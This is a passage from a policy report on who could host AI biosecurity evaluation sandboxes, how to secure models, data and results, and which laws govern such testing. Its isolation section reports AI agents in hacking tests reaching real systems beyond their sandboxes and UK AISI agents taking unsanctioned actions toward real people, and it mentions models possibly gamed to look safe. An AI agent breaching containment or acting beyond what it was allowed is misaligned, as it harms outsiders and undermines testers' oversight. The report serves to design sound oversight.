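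Without that basis, an administration can easily change what CAISI does. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 at President Biden's direction and renamed it in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation. One small body therefore has to both promote an industry and look for its most dangerous products. In April 2026 the administration also changed its plan to make a former Anthropic researcher the director (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An evaluator this exposed to politics may find it hard to report unwelcome results.

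NSCEB's proposed biosecurity body would also be in the Commerce Department, but it would use a sandbox to refine oversight methods, not to measure what AI models can do. The closest provision now before Congress is section 5 of S. 3741, which would give NIST similar work but no power over AI developers.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy could offer far more people and buildings. Its 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill that also cited the department's classified computing. Most of these employees are not biologists, but some of the laboratories do biological research, and ten of the 17 already belong to the TRAINS taskforce. The bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years for an AI programme that included risk evaluation.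 AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

That programme would also have developed AI models, so the department would have had its own reasons to want AI to succeed. Foreign governments may also hesitate to send it their companies' models or their own threat data, because it looks after the American nuclear arsenal.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make the Department of Energy the host and give it the strongest powers in any of these proposals. The Secretary of Energy would have to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1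 million a day.

The ban on release applies only to developers that do not take part in the programme, so one that supplied everything the Secretary asked for could release a model even if the evaluators had found it alarming. The Secretary might be able to delay a release by continuing to ask for material, but the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for future rules, and it does not present such delays as a way to block dangerous models. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

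The bill does not mention biology, but biological misuse would fit its category of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government", though less clearly if a private individual acted alone. The bill would exclude most biological design tools because it covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than these tools typically use. The small company with the protein-design model would therefore have no duty to take part. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution for it to take effect.

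The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no further action by June 2026. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

Two earlier Senate bills, the TEST AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have brought NIST and the Energy Department together to build testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems, using the national laboratories' resources. The second would also have given CAISI's predecessor a basis in law. Neither would have required developers to hand over models. The Senate commerce committee approved both in July 2024, but they lapsed when that Congress ended. Their division of labour still looks sensible, because CAISI could manage relations with the companies while the laboratories supplied resources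 it could not afford.

### The Pentagon

The Department of Defense knows a lot about biological threats, runs its own laboratories and is used to protecting secrets. But neither its section 236 pilot nor the sandbox in H.R. 9626 included any power over AI developers.

A military department's main weakness as a host is that it also wants to use the technology. An office looking for better medical countermeasures or materials may be reluctant to report that its most promising design tool is dangerous. Secret military tests of biological AI could also look like weapons research to other governments, even if they were entirely defensive. Publishing the results could reduce that suspicion, but the department would often have good reasons not to.

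The June 2026 executive order has already given the NSA, which is part of the department, a leading role in reviewing AI models. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" (Budd, 2026). That expertise is a good reason to let the NSA judge whether a model can break into computers, but it is little evidence that the agency could judge a virology experiment.

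### An independent non-profit

SecureBio is an example of a non-profit that has gathered substantial biological expertise. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that its AI team tripled in size in 2025. SecureBio also won a research contract from CAISI and joined a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. An American military laboratory would have found it harder to work for the EU, so a non-profit may have the best chance of winning trust abroad.

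Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI work, say the non-profit is funded by a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and by licences it sells to several leading AI developers. SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data. This work probably makes the models safer, but it means SecureBio helps build the safeguards of companies whose models it assesses. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest when they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

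A government could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting fees from all developers and choosing the evaluator itself, so that no company could replace an evaluator it found too strict. A non-profit would still need legal authority to demand access to models, and its staff would need security clearances to see secret threat data. The British government has announced no such powers for its AI Biosecurity Lab.

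### The developers themselves

Developers could run the sandbox and invite outside evaluators in. They have the models and the computers, and would not have to send their most valuable files anywhere. They can also begin testing while a model is still in training, well before a government normally sees it.

Developers would also be judging products they want to sell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets out Anthropic's own thresholds for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. But the policy says the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

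A host also has to check that the safeguards it tested are the ones in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An evaluator could have tested the public version thoroughly and still missed this. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the gap shows that oversight has to cover where a model runs as well as what it can do.

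### How the hosts compare

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these qualities.

| Host | Biological expertise | Secure facilities | Independence | Trust of companies | Trust of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Modest, with help from other agencies | Few of its own | Fairly good from companies, weak from the White House | High | Good with Britain, less certain elsewhere |
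| Energy Department laboratories | Strong | Strong | Good from companies, but the department also develops AI | Uncertain if participation is compulsory | Limited by nuclear weapons work |
| Pentagon | Strong on threats and countermeasures | Strong | Weak, because it wants to use the products | Mixed | Low |
| Independent non-profit | Strong at the best organisations | Usually limited | Depends on who pays | High when companies choose it | Potentially the highest |
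| Developers with outside evaluators | Uneven | Strong for models, weak for biology | Low | Highest | Low without outside checks |

CAISI and the laboratories complement each other better than any other pair. A non-profit such as SecureBio could also design some of the tests or check the results, but it should not do both for the same model.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Evaluators can measure what a model does, but deciding how much danger is acceptable involves a value judgement. Suppose a model would pass a wet-lab trial if it no more than doubled the share of novices who complete the core tasks. In the Active Site trial, the completion rate with AI was about 0.8 times the rate without it, which would pass. But a trial of that size would probably have missed a true doubling, so the pass would be weak evidence of safety. Whoever sets the pass mark should also specify, before the trial begins,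 how much uncertainty is acceptable.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is harder to reduce to a number. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. The company later concluded that its Mythos 5.1 model did not cross it. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a company that can change its own threshold between models will face suspicion when it finds that the next model falls below it.

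The American measures do not solve this problem. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no pass mark, and the executive order's threshold covers only hacking. A sensible division of responsibility would have evaluators recommend a threshold and explain how uncertain their tests are, and have a minister or agency head who answers to the legislature make and publish the decision. The developer could comment on the decision but not veto it.

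### Who sees the results, and who can stop a release?

Developers need detailed results to fix their models, and officials responsible for public safety need enough detail to act. Under the executive order, Budd points out, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Companies would be surer of getting results under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require the programme to give each participant a formal report of the risks it found. Congress would get trends and recommendations. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone outside the executive branch could examine the models' raw answers, which makes evaluators' mistakes harder to find.

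CAISI cannot stop a release, and the executive order does not authorise licences. The White House nevertheless influenced two releases in June 2026. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the rollout of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, though chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

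Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model after a government directive, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Officials feared that users could get around safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks and block help with biological weapons. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that, as far as anyone knew, the government had never told a leading AI company to shut off a model.

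These cases show that the government can get a release restricted. But they are a poor model for a sandbox, because a company cannot know in advance which result will trigger a restriction or what it must do to lift one. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests have damaged trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help rebuild that trust.

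Evaluators probably should not have the power to stop a release. Companies share more with evaluators who cannot punish them, and evaluators have less reason to soften a finding if someone else decides how to respond. But they should be required to report serious results, within a fixed time, to an official with the power to act. Otherwise, an alarming result could be reported only to the developer, in confidence.

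Someone also has to check the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, assess CAISI+ after three years, and that the National Academies study its scientific rigour. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for independent assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible". One useful blind test would be to give the evaluators two versions of a model, one with its biological knowledge deliberately reduced, and see whether they could tell which was which. This would reveal a test that misses real differences in capability much sooner than a review after three years.

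### Should CAISI publish its assessments?

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June 2026 that the White House had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, the instruction came amid a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Seventeen days later, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter cites the Journal and does not independently confirm the instruction.

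A pause is also different from a permanent ban, and the original reason for a pause may have passed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework required by the order on schedule, by 1 August. It is unclear whether CAISI has since resumed publishing its own assessments. Its partner Scale AI published its DualChem results in October, so any restriction evidently did not cover everything connected with CAISI.

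The case for secrecy is reasonable. A ranking of models by how much they helped with dangerous biology would be an information hazard, and a description of how testers got past a safeguard could serve as instructions until the developer fixed the safeguard. Companies might also share less if they expected every weakness to become public. Budd himself accepts that the government has to consider the theft of American technology and attempts by hostile states to manipulate AI systems.

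The argument against secrecy is that nobody outside government can learn from a hidden result or notice that it is wrong. Budd argues that CAISI's published work helps other researchers, and that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models let businesses avoid unsafe products. These examples concern cybersecurity and comparisons with China, so they do not show that publishing biological results would be equally useful. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to hide an embarrassing finding or cite a reassuring one that rests on a weak test.

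Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by publishing their methods and withholding the dangerous details. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that asks developers to explain what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results influenced decisions. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know which details are safe to release but may also benefit if more companies commission good evaluations. A government tester could follow the same standard, publish its overall conclusion when it finished, and delay the comparison between models until developers had fixed the flaws.

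### What can an outside reviewer check?

SecureBio's 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of another way to examine evidence that a company cannot publish in full. Anthropic leaves some sensitive details out of its public risk reports. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent critique of a later Anthropic assessment, describes the SecureBio review as the minimum that companies should allow. In this kind of review, the reviewer sees all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, gets answers to follow-up questions, and then publishes its own conclusions about the risk.

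The critique describes these terms of access but not SecureBio's verdict on the risk. A review by METR shows that a reviewer with such access may disagree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different part of the February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Readers could not see everything that METR saw, but they learned that a qualified outsider considered the argument inadequate.

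A reviewer with access to the data but not the model can check whether the company's results support its conclusion, but cannot tell whether better testing would have drawn out more capability. The critique's example is a biological design task from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of software tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The critique estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Someone would have to rerun the task with a larger allowance to learn whether this affected the score.

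A reviewer also cannot make up for evidence that the company never collected. Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement for Mythos 5.1, and the critique suggests that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic has also cited SecureBio's benchmarks in its documentation, so SecureBio could end up reviewing how a company interpreted tests that SecureBio designed. A second reviewer who had no part in designing those tests would be better placed to question whether they measured the right thing.

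Such reviews are also mostly optional. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's policy requires an independent review only when a model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the report. The policy ties "highly capable" to a model's ability to automate research, so a model could become dangerous in biology without triggering the requirement. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer. It had not requested one for the August report, according to The Next Web.

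Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The critique, which used only public evidence, agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. A public host with a legal right to the same records that SecureBio saw could review every major model, including those whose developers would prefer no outside review.

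## How could the models, data and results be kept secure?

A sandbox that held several developers' best models alongside government knowledge of biological threats would be an attractive target. Its host would have to protect the models' weights, sensitive biological data and any hazardous material the models produced, and also protect the outside world from the AI agents under test. Some of these protections make the test results less accurate, so the host can't just choose the strictest version of each.

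### What needs protecting, and from whom?

The model's weights are probably the most valuable target, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main adversaries. They can sometimes copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a new model on a large number of its answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it with OpenAI's models.

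Weights can also leak by accident. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model still under development, to approved outside researchers. The full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall the copies strangers had downloaded.

Threats to biological data include insiders with a legitimate login as well as hackers. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero argue in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI* (2024) that most biological data should stay open. They would restrict only a narrow class concerning pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and let researchers with a legitimate need apply for access. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) asks who would count as a legitimate user and who would decide. It also points out that pathogen genomes are already widely available, so restricting one more copy would achieve little. A sandbox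 would do better to focus on protecting data that are not yet public, including its own test questions and answers.

A test may produce hazardous outputs that did not exist before, such as a dangerous design or a workable set of instructions. An outsider could steal these outputs, or an evaluator could misuse a model that refuses fewer requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats deliberate misuse by evaluators as an extreme case, but the host still has to plan for it.

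The outside world needs protection even when no human intends harm, because an agent pursuing its task may contact people or change systems that its testers never meant it to reach. Hurel and colleagues call this "model misbehaviour" but focus on human adversaries and mistakes. Their paper, which Google supported, also leaves out tests by government regulators, so it covers only part of what a public sandbox would need.

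### How would evaluators reach the model?

Suppose a government team wants to test an unreleased AI agent on 50 computer-based tasks about working with a harmless virus. The developer has agreed to supply a version that refuses fewer requests. The team wants to keep its tasks and marking criteria secret, and has to decide where the model will run.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators gain | Main weakness | Main cost |
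|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over the weights | Full control of the model, and questions the developer never sees | One more place from which someone could steal the model | Secure computers powerful enough to run it |
| The evaluators connect remotely | A quick start, with no weights to guard | The developer may be able to see the questions | Developer staff to set up and support special access |
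| The evaluators work at the developer's site | Deeper access without moving the weights | The developer controls the building and the computers | Travel, escorts and secure rooms |

Security depends on how much access evaluators have to a model, as well as where the testing happens. Evaluators with what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access can only put questions to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect its internal workings and train it further. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but Hurel and colleagues rate the power to modify a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Black-box access to the reduced-refusal version would probably be enough for the virus tasks. The team would need to modify the model only if it wanted to know what abilities a thief could add by training it further.

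Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

Most discussion of access is about protecting the developer's secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the evaluators' privacy and security equally crucial and often overlooked. A developer that saw the evaluators' test questions could train its next model to answer them badly so that it looks safe.

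A newer arrangement is meant to protect both the developer's model and the evaluators' questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that placed both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read in full. This hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that Singapore's AI safety institute was one of the evaluators. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried a similar system in 2024, but with a public model and part of a public biology dataset, so the trial put no confidential material at risk.

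The pilot is promising, though Flash-Lite is a lightweight model and answering prompts is much simpler than running an agent for hours. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also need everyone involved to be online at the same time. In biological testing, a developer that cannot see the questions or answers also cannot notice an evaluator misusing the model, so somebody else would have to watch the evaluators.

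### Isolation has to be verified

The team would run the agent on isolated computers with no internet connection. The team would have to copy all the software and reference material onto those computers beforehand, which would make a test slower to prepare and harder to change.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agents undergoing hacking tests reached real systems outside test environments that the testers had thought were contained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found activity beyond the intended boundaries.

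UK AISI's case that summer was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and had switched off some safety filters. The agents then took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The institute said no real-world harm resulted. The agents had not escaped, but the incident shows the risk of testing a capable agent on the live internet.

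A biological sandbox needs the same precautions, even though none of these tests concerned biology, because a general-purpose agent can still use its programming skills on a biology task.

Containment failures can be rare enough to escape a spot check. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000, according to Help Net Security. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. It makes more sense to test the boundary before each evaluation by confirming that nothing inside can reach the outside. Ideally, someone other than the environment's builders would do this, since builders tend to check for the mistakes they have already thought of.

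The team also should not rely on the agent to stop. The three Anthropic models responded differently to signs that their targets were real, and only the newest stopped on its own.

Anthropic has since tightened its rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must work offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, set explicit boundaries and monitor the model continuously, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. These checks take staff time and will sometimes delay a test, but that seems reasonable. A public sandbox could adopt the same rules for biological tests.

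### People, records and grading

The host would vet everyone who worked on the test, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that vetting may not reliably predict who will turn malicious later and can miss visitors and outside collaborators. Strict vetting also shrinks an already small pool of potential testers. The Forum says few outside organisations can run rigorous and secure assessments, and Hanke and colleagues make a similar point about experts who can judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons is accurate.

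The host should limit what any one person can do. It could block computer administrators from reading the questions and biologists from copying the model, since neither group would need to. Accounts would expire automatically when the test ended. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an opinion piece named after the secure rooms where governments handle classified material, suggests giving auditors laptops used only to view and operate a remote system. Security staff could lock a laptop remotely if its user behaved oddly. Such controls make work slower and more awkward, and they cannot stop people from remembering what they read.

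The system would also log who connected, which files they opened and what the agent did. Logs help the team investigate a leak and may deter one. But a complete log includes the agent's answers, so it can become the most hazardous file the team holds. The team could store the answers separately and give only the graders access, though this would make the logs harder for security staff to interpret.

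Marking exposes more people to the agent's answers. If the agent attempts each of the 50 tasks five times, experts would need about 83 hours to mark all 250 answers at 20 minutes each. Another AI model inside the environment could do the first marking, and experts could check a random 50 answers in about 17 hours. Fewer people would then read potentially dangerous text, but the marking model might make the same mistakes as the tested agent. The experts would have to measure how often it was wrong before anyone relied on its scores.

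After the test, the team would release the score but not the text it was based on. The public report might state that the agent succeeded in 100 of 250 attempts (40%), and describe the type of task and how the team marked it. Someone outside the team would check that nothing else left the environment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit that would limit how much information evaluators could extract from the protected system.

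Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts set how many hours evaluators have to tell the developer about a dual-use capability they discover. A short deadline helps the developer act quickly, but it may force evaluators to report a finding before they have checked it. The developer would receive the details of the finding through a separate secure channel.

### Would a sealed test understate the danger?

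The 40% in this example comes from an agent with no internet connection. With one, it could have looked up papers, downloaded software or used an online design tool, and might have done much better. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas current models can use tools and keep track of information across many steps. An evaluator who removes those tools tests a weaker system than someone misusing the model would have.

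This error is mostly an underestimate. Access to more tools would rarely make an agent less capable, so a high score in isolation is informative. A low score could mean that the agent lacks the ability, or only that it lacked the tools. The team could therefore begin with a sealed test and add tools only if the score was low enough to be ambiguous, which would avoid some of the riskier tests.

Simulated services are the safest tools to add. The team could provide a saved library of scientific papers, a copy of a public database and a mock website for ordering supplies. Suppose the agent's success rate then rose to 56% (140 of 250). The team would know that tools helped with these tasks, but not how much more the real internet would help. It should therefore publish the success rates from before and after adding these services, and present neither as the most the agent could achieve. The simulation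 could also overstate the agent's ability. If the library held only the most relevant papers, for example, the agent would not have to pick them out itself.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, or it may treat a real system as simulated. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI was still unsure after its own incident how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

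Harmless proxies limit the damage if the isolation fails. A leaked plan for working with a harmless virus would be much less useful to an attacker than one for a dangerous pathogen. However, as with any test that uses proxies, it is uncertain how well they predict the real danger.

Automated laboratories need a firmer barrier, because an error there could produce physical material. The simplest barrier is to have no network connection between the agent and the robots, so that a person has to review each plan and transfer it by hand. This would be slow. OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 experiments, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 600 hours. Reviewers could approve experiments in batches and allow only materials from a fixed list, but they would understand less about the purpose of each experiment. NTI says it is an open question what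 information anyone would need to tell that an automated experiment is harmful.

Separating the agent from the robots also keeps evaluators from measuring part of the risk. Hanke and colleagues want evaluators to consider what a model could do with other AI models and automated laboratories, not just on its own. The team could study this with simulated robots first, then run a few approved experiments on harmless materials. But the team would still learn little about an agent that could run thousands of experiments and correct its own mistakes.

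### Do the tests create new hazards?

Even a secure sandbox might create the dangerous information it was meant to guard against. Hanke and colleagues warn that evaluations of biological models could yield "misuse roadmaps". A sandbox would collect the questions, prompts and answers in one place, already sorted by how well they worked.

The usual answer is to use proxies, restrict access to the material and report as little of it as possible. Hanke and colleagues oppose laboratory tests that would confirm a pandemic-level capability, and recommend safe proxies where evaluators need some laboratory work. Proxies can also help answer questions about training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an attempt to find out, without letting the evaluator read the private training data, whether a language model had learned about particular biological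 agents, which stood in for potentially more dangerous ones.

Supporters of testing can also argue that skipping a test does not remove a model's dangerous capabilities. If a developer releases the model untested, users may produce the same outputs that a test would have, but without monitoring. This argument is strong for widely available language models and weaker for a specialised design tool that few people could use.

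A proxy makes the output safer, but someone could adapt the method to a dangerous purpose, so Hanke and colleagues would keep the details of proxy evaluations secret too. Restricted storage can fail, and Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results. The team could delete the answers after grading them, but then nobody could check the grading.

Limited reporting doesn't remove the risk of misuse. Hanke and colleagues note that even a general statement that a model can provide information on bioweapons might attract people who want to misuse it. Withholding the statement may not help if the developer normally publishes its results, because readers could notice the omission.

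The security problem is worst for biological design tools, because a test might produce a dangerous design that did not exist before. Before running such a test, the team should ask whether the result would change anyone's decision. If the developer plans to apply its strictest safeguards whatever the score, there is little reason to generate the designs. The test is easier to justify if the score would determine whether the developer lets anyone download the model, since the developer could not take the model back afterwards.

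## Which laws apply to testing AI against biological threats?

A test run entirely on computers breaks few American laws as long as its purpose is protective. Most rules on biological weapons and research apply only when someone makes, buys or handles biological material. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI in the biological sciences. Evaluators therefore have to work with a treaty, criminal statutes, funding conditions and contracts, few of which were written with AI in mind.

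### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and bans states from developing or possessing biological weapons. The convention supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only the use of these weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.

Article I, as the National Academies reproduce it, has two parts. The first bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping a biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes. The second bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use these agents or toxins in war or for any other hostile purpose.

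The first part depends on purpose rather than a list of organisms, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a virus that an army may not keep for an attack. The wording also covers organisms that nobody had imagined when the convention opened for signature in 1972, including any that an AI model designs.

The word "protective" in Article I allows defensive testing, but the article does not specify how much. A government that secretly wants a dangerous agent for war can claim the same protective purpose as one that makes it to check its vaccines. Other states have to judge the claim from the quantities, the equipment and how open the government has been.

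### The matching crime in American law

The convention binds governments. In 1990 Congress extended the convention's prohibitions to individuals and companies by creating section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. Attempts and conspiracies are crimes too, as the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains, and so is knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to commit the offence.

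Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a lesser offence carries up to 10 years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone wanted a weapon. The statute lists "bona fide research" as a peaceful purpose, while Article I of the treaty does not mention research separately. Congress also added a note that it did not intend the act to restrict peaceful scientific research.

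### Could a computer-only test break these rules?

Good-faith testing of an AI model would almost certainly not violate the laws against biological weapons. US law defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either that can cause harm, and a genome sequence in a computer file is none of these. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing and producing weapons but does not mention research, so asking a model questions to find out what it knows is very different from what the treaty forbids.

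Design is the harder case. Someone who uses an AI model to design a virus that they intend to make and release could be guilty of attempt or conspiracy before any virus exists. A state that did the same might already have begun to "develop" a weapon. The files could look identical to those from a safety test, so the difference would be what the people meant to do with them.

Another American statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient plans to. Evaluators who keep a model's answers among themselves have no such intent. A careless leak would not be a crime under this statute either, however damaging it was.

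Evaluators can protect themselves by recording their purpose before they start. A written plan could explain why each sensitive task is necessary, who will see the answers and when the team will delete them. An outside official could then confirm that the team followed the plan. The plan and the confirmation would be useful evidence in court, although a false plan would not make a weapons project legal.

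Once someone makes material, the possession offence becomes relevant, and both type and quantity matter. A few test tubes of a harmless proxy are easy to justify, but a larger amount of dangerous material is much harder, especially if the laboratory keeps it after the test.

### The secret projects of 2001

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* records. Defensive research continued, and on 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported that some of it had been secret. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) summarises the report, in which several American officials said the secret work tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

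The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists three projects. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small plant from commercially available parts to produce harmless stand-ins for anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a small Soviet biological bomb.

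The government defended the work as protective. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said it was "fully in accordance with" the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. At the Pentagon's *News Briefing* (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke also called it consistent with American treaty obligations.

That defence is strongest for the plant, which produced nothing dangerous. It is weaker for the anthrax strain because the agent would have been real, though a small amount might be justified for checking a vaccine. The bomb is the hardest to defend because the second part of Article I has no exception for protective purposes. The government had to argue that its model bomb was not "designed" for hostile use, which is presumably why intelligence officials told the Times that it had no fuse.

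Secrecy made all of this look worse. The story appeared after the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have strengthened the convention, partly through declarations about biodefence work. Clarke denied any connection and said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. According to the Acronym Institute, allies were privately angry but kept quiet out of sympathy after the 11 September attacks. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that such threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the attacks that a stronger norm would have prevented.

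The plant that made a harmless stand-in for anthrax is the closest precedent for a wet-lab AI test. Its builders wanted to learn what someone could do with ordinary purchases, much as the Active Site trial used a harmless virus to learn what novices could do with a chatbot. Active Site published its methods and results, whereas other governments learned about the plant from a newspaper. A classified programme that asked AI models to design pathogens and then made some of those pathogens would be closer to the more controversial projects.

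#### What could a sandbox disclose?

States that have joined the convention are supposed to exchange information every year about their biodefence programmes and important laboratories. The convention also lets them consult one another about suspected breaches and complain to the UN Security Council. It has no inspectors, so the system relies heavily on governments choosing to report. The United States, for example, left the CIA's bomb project out of its annual returns, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*.

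Even so, a modest disclosure can help. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued, in an editorial written after the story broke, that other states would generally be reassured if governments routinely declared the location and general nature of their biodefence work. The same facts could do damage if they leaked. A sandbox host could likewise disclose the facility's location, the kinds of tests it runs and whether anyone there makes biological material, without publishing any test questions. It could also invite an allied testing institute to observe.

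### Select agents

The Federal Select Agent Program controls certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register before they possess a listed agent, and the government screens the people who will have access. A person who knowingly possesses one without registration faces up to five years in prison, even if the research has a harmless purpose. The law also bars certain people from possessing these agents, including convicted felons and, unless they are permanent US residents, nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism.

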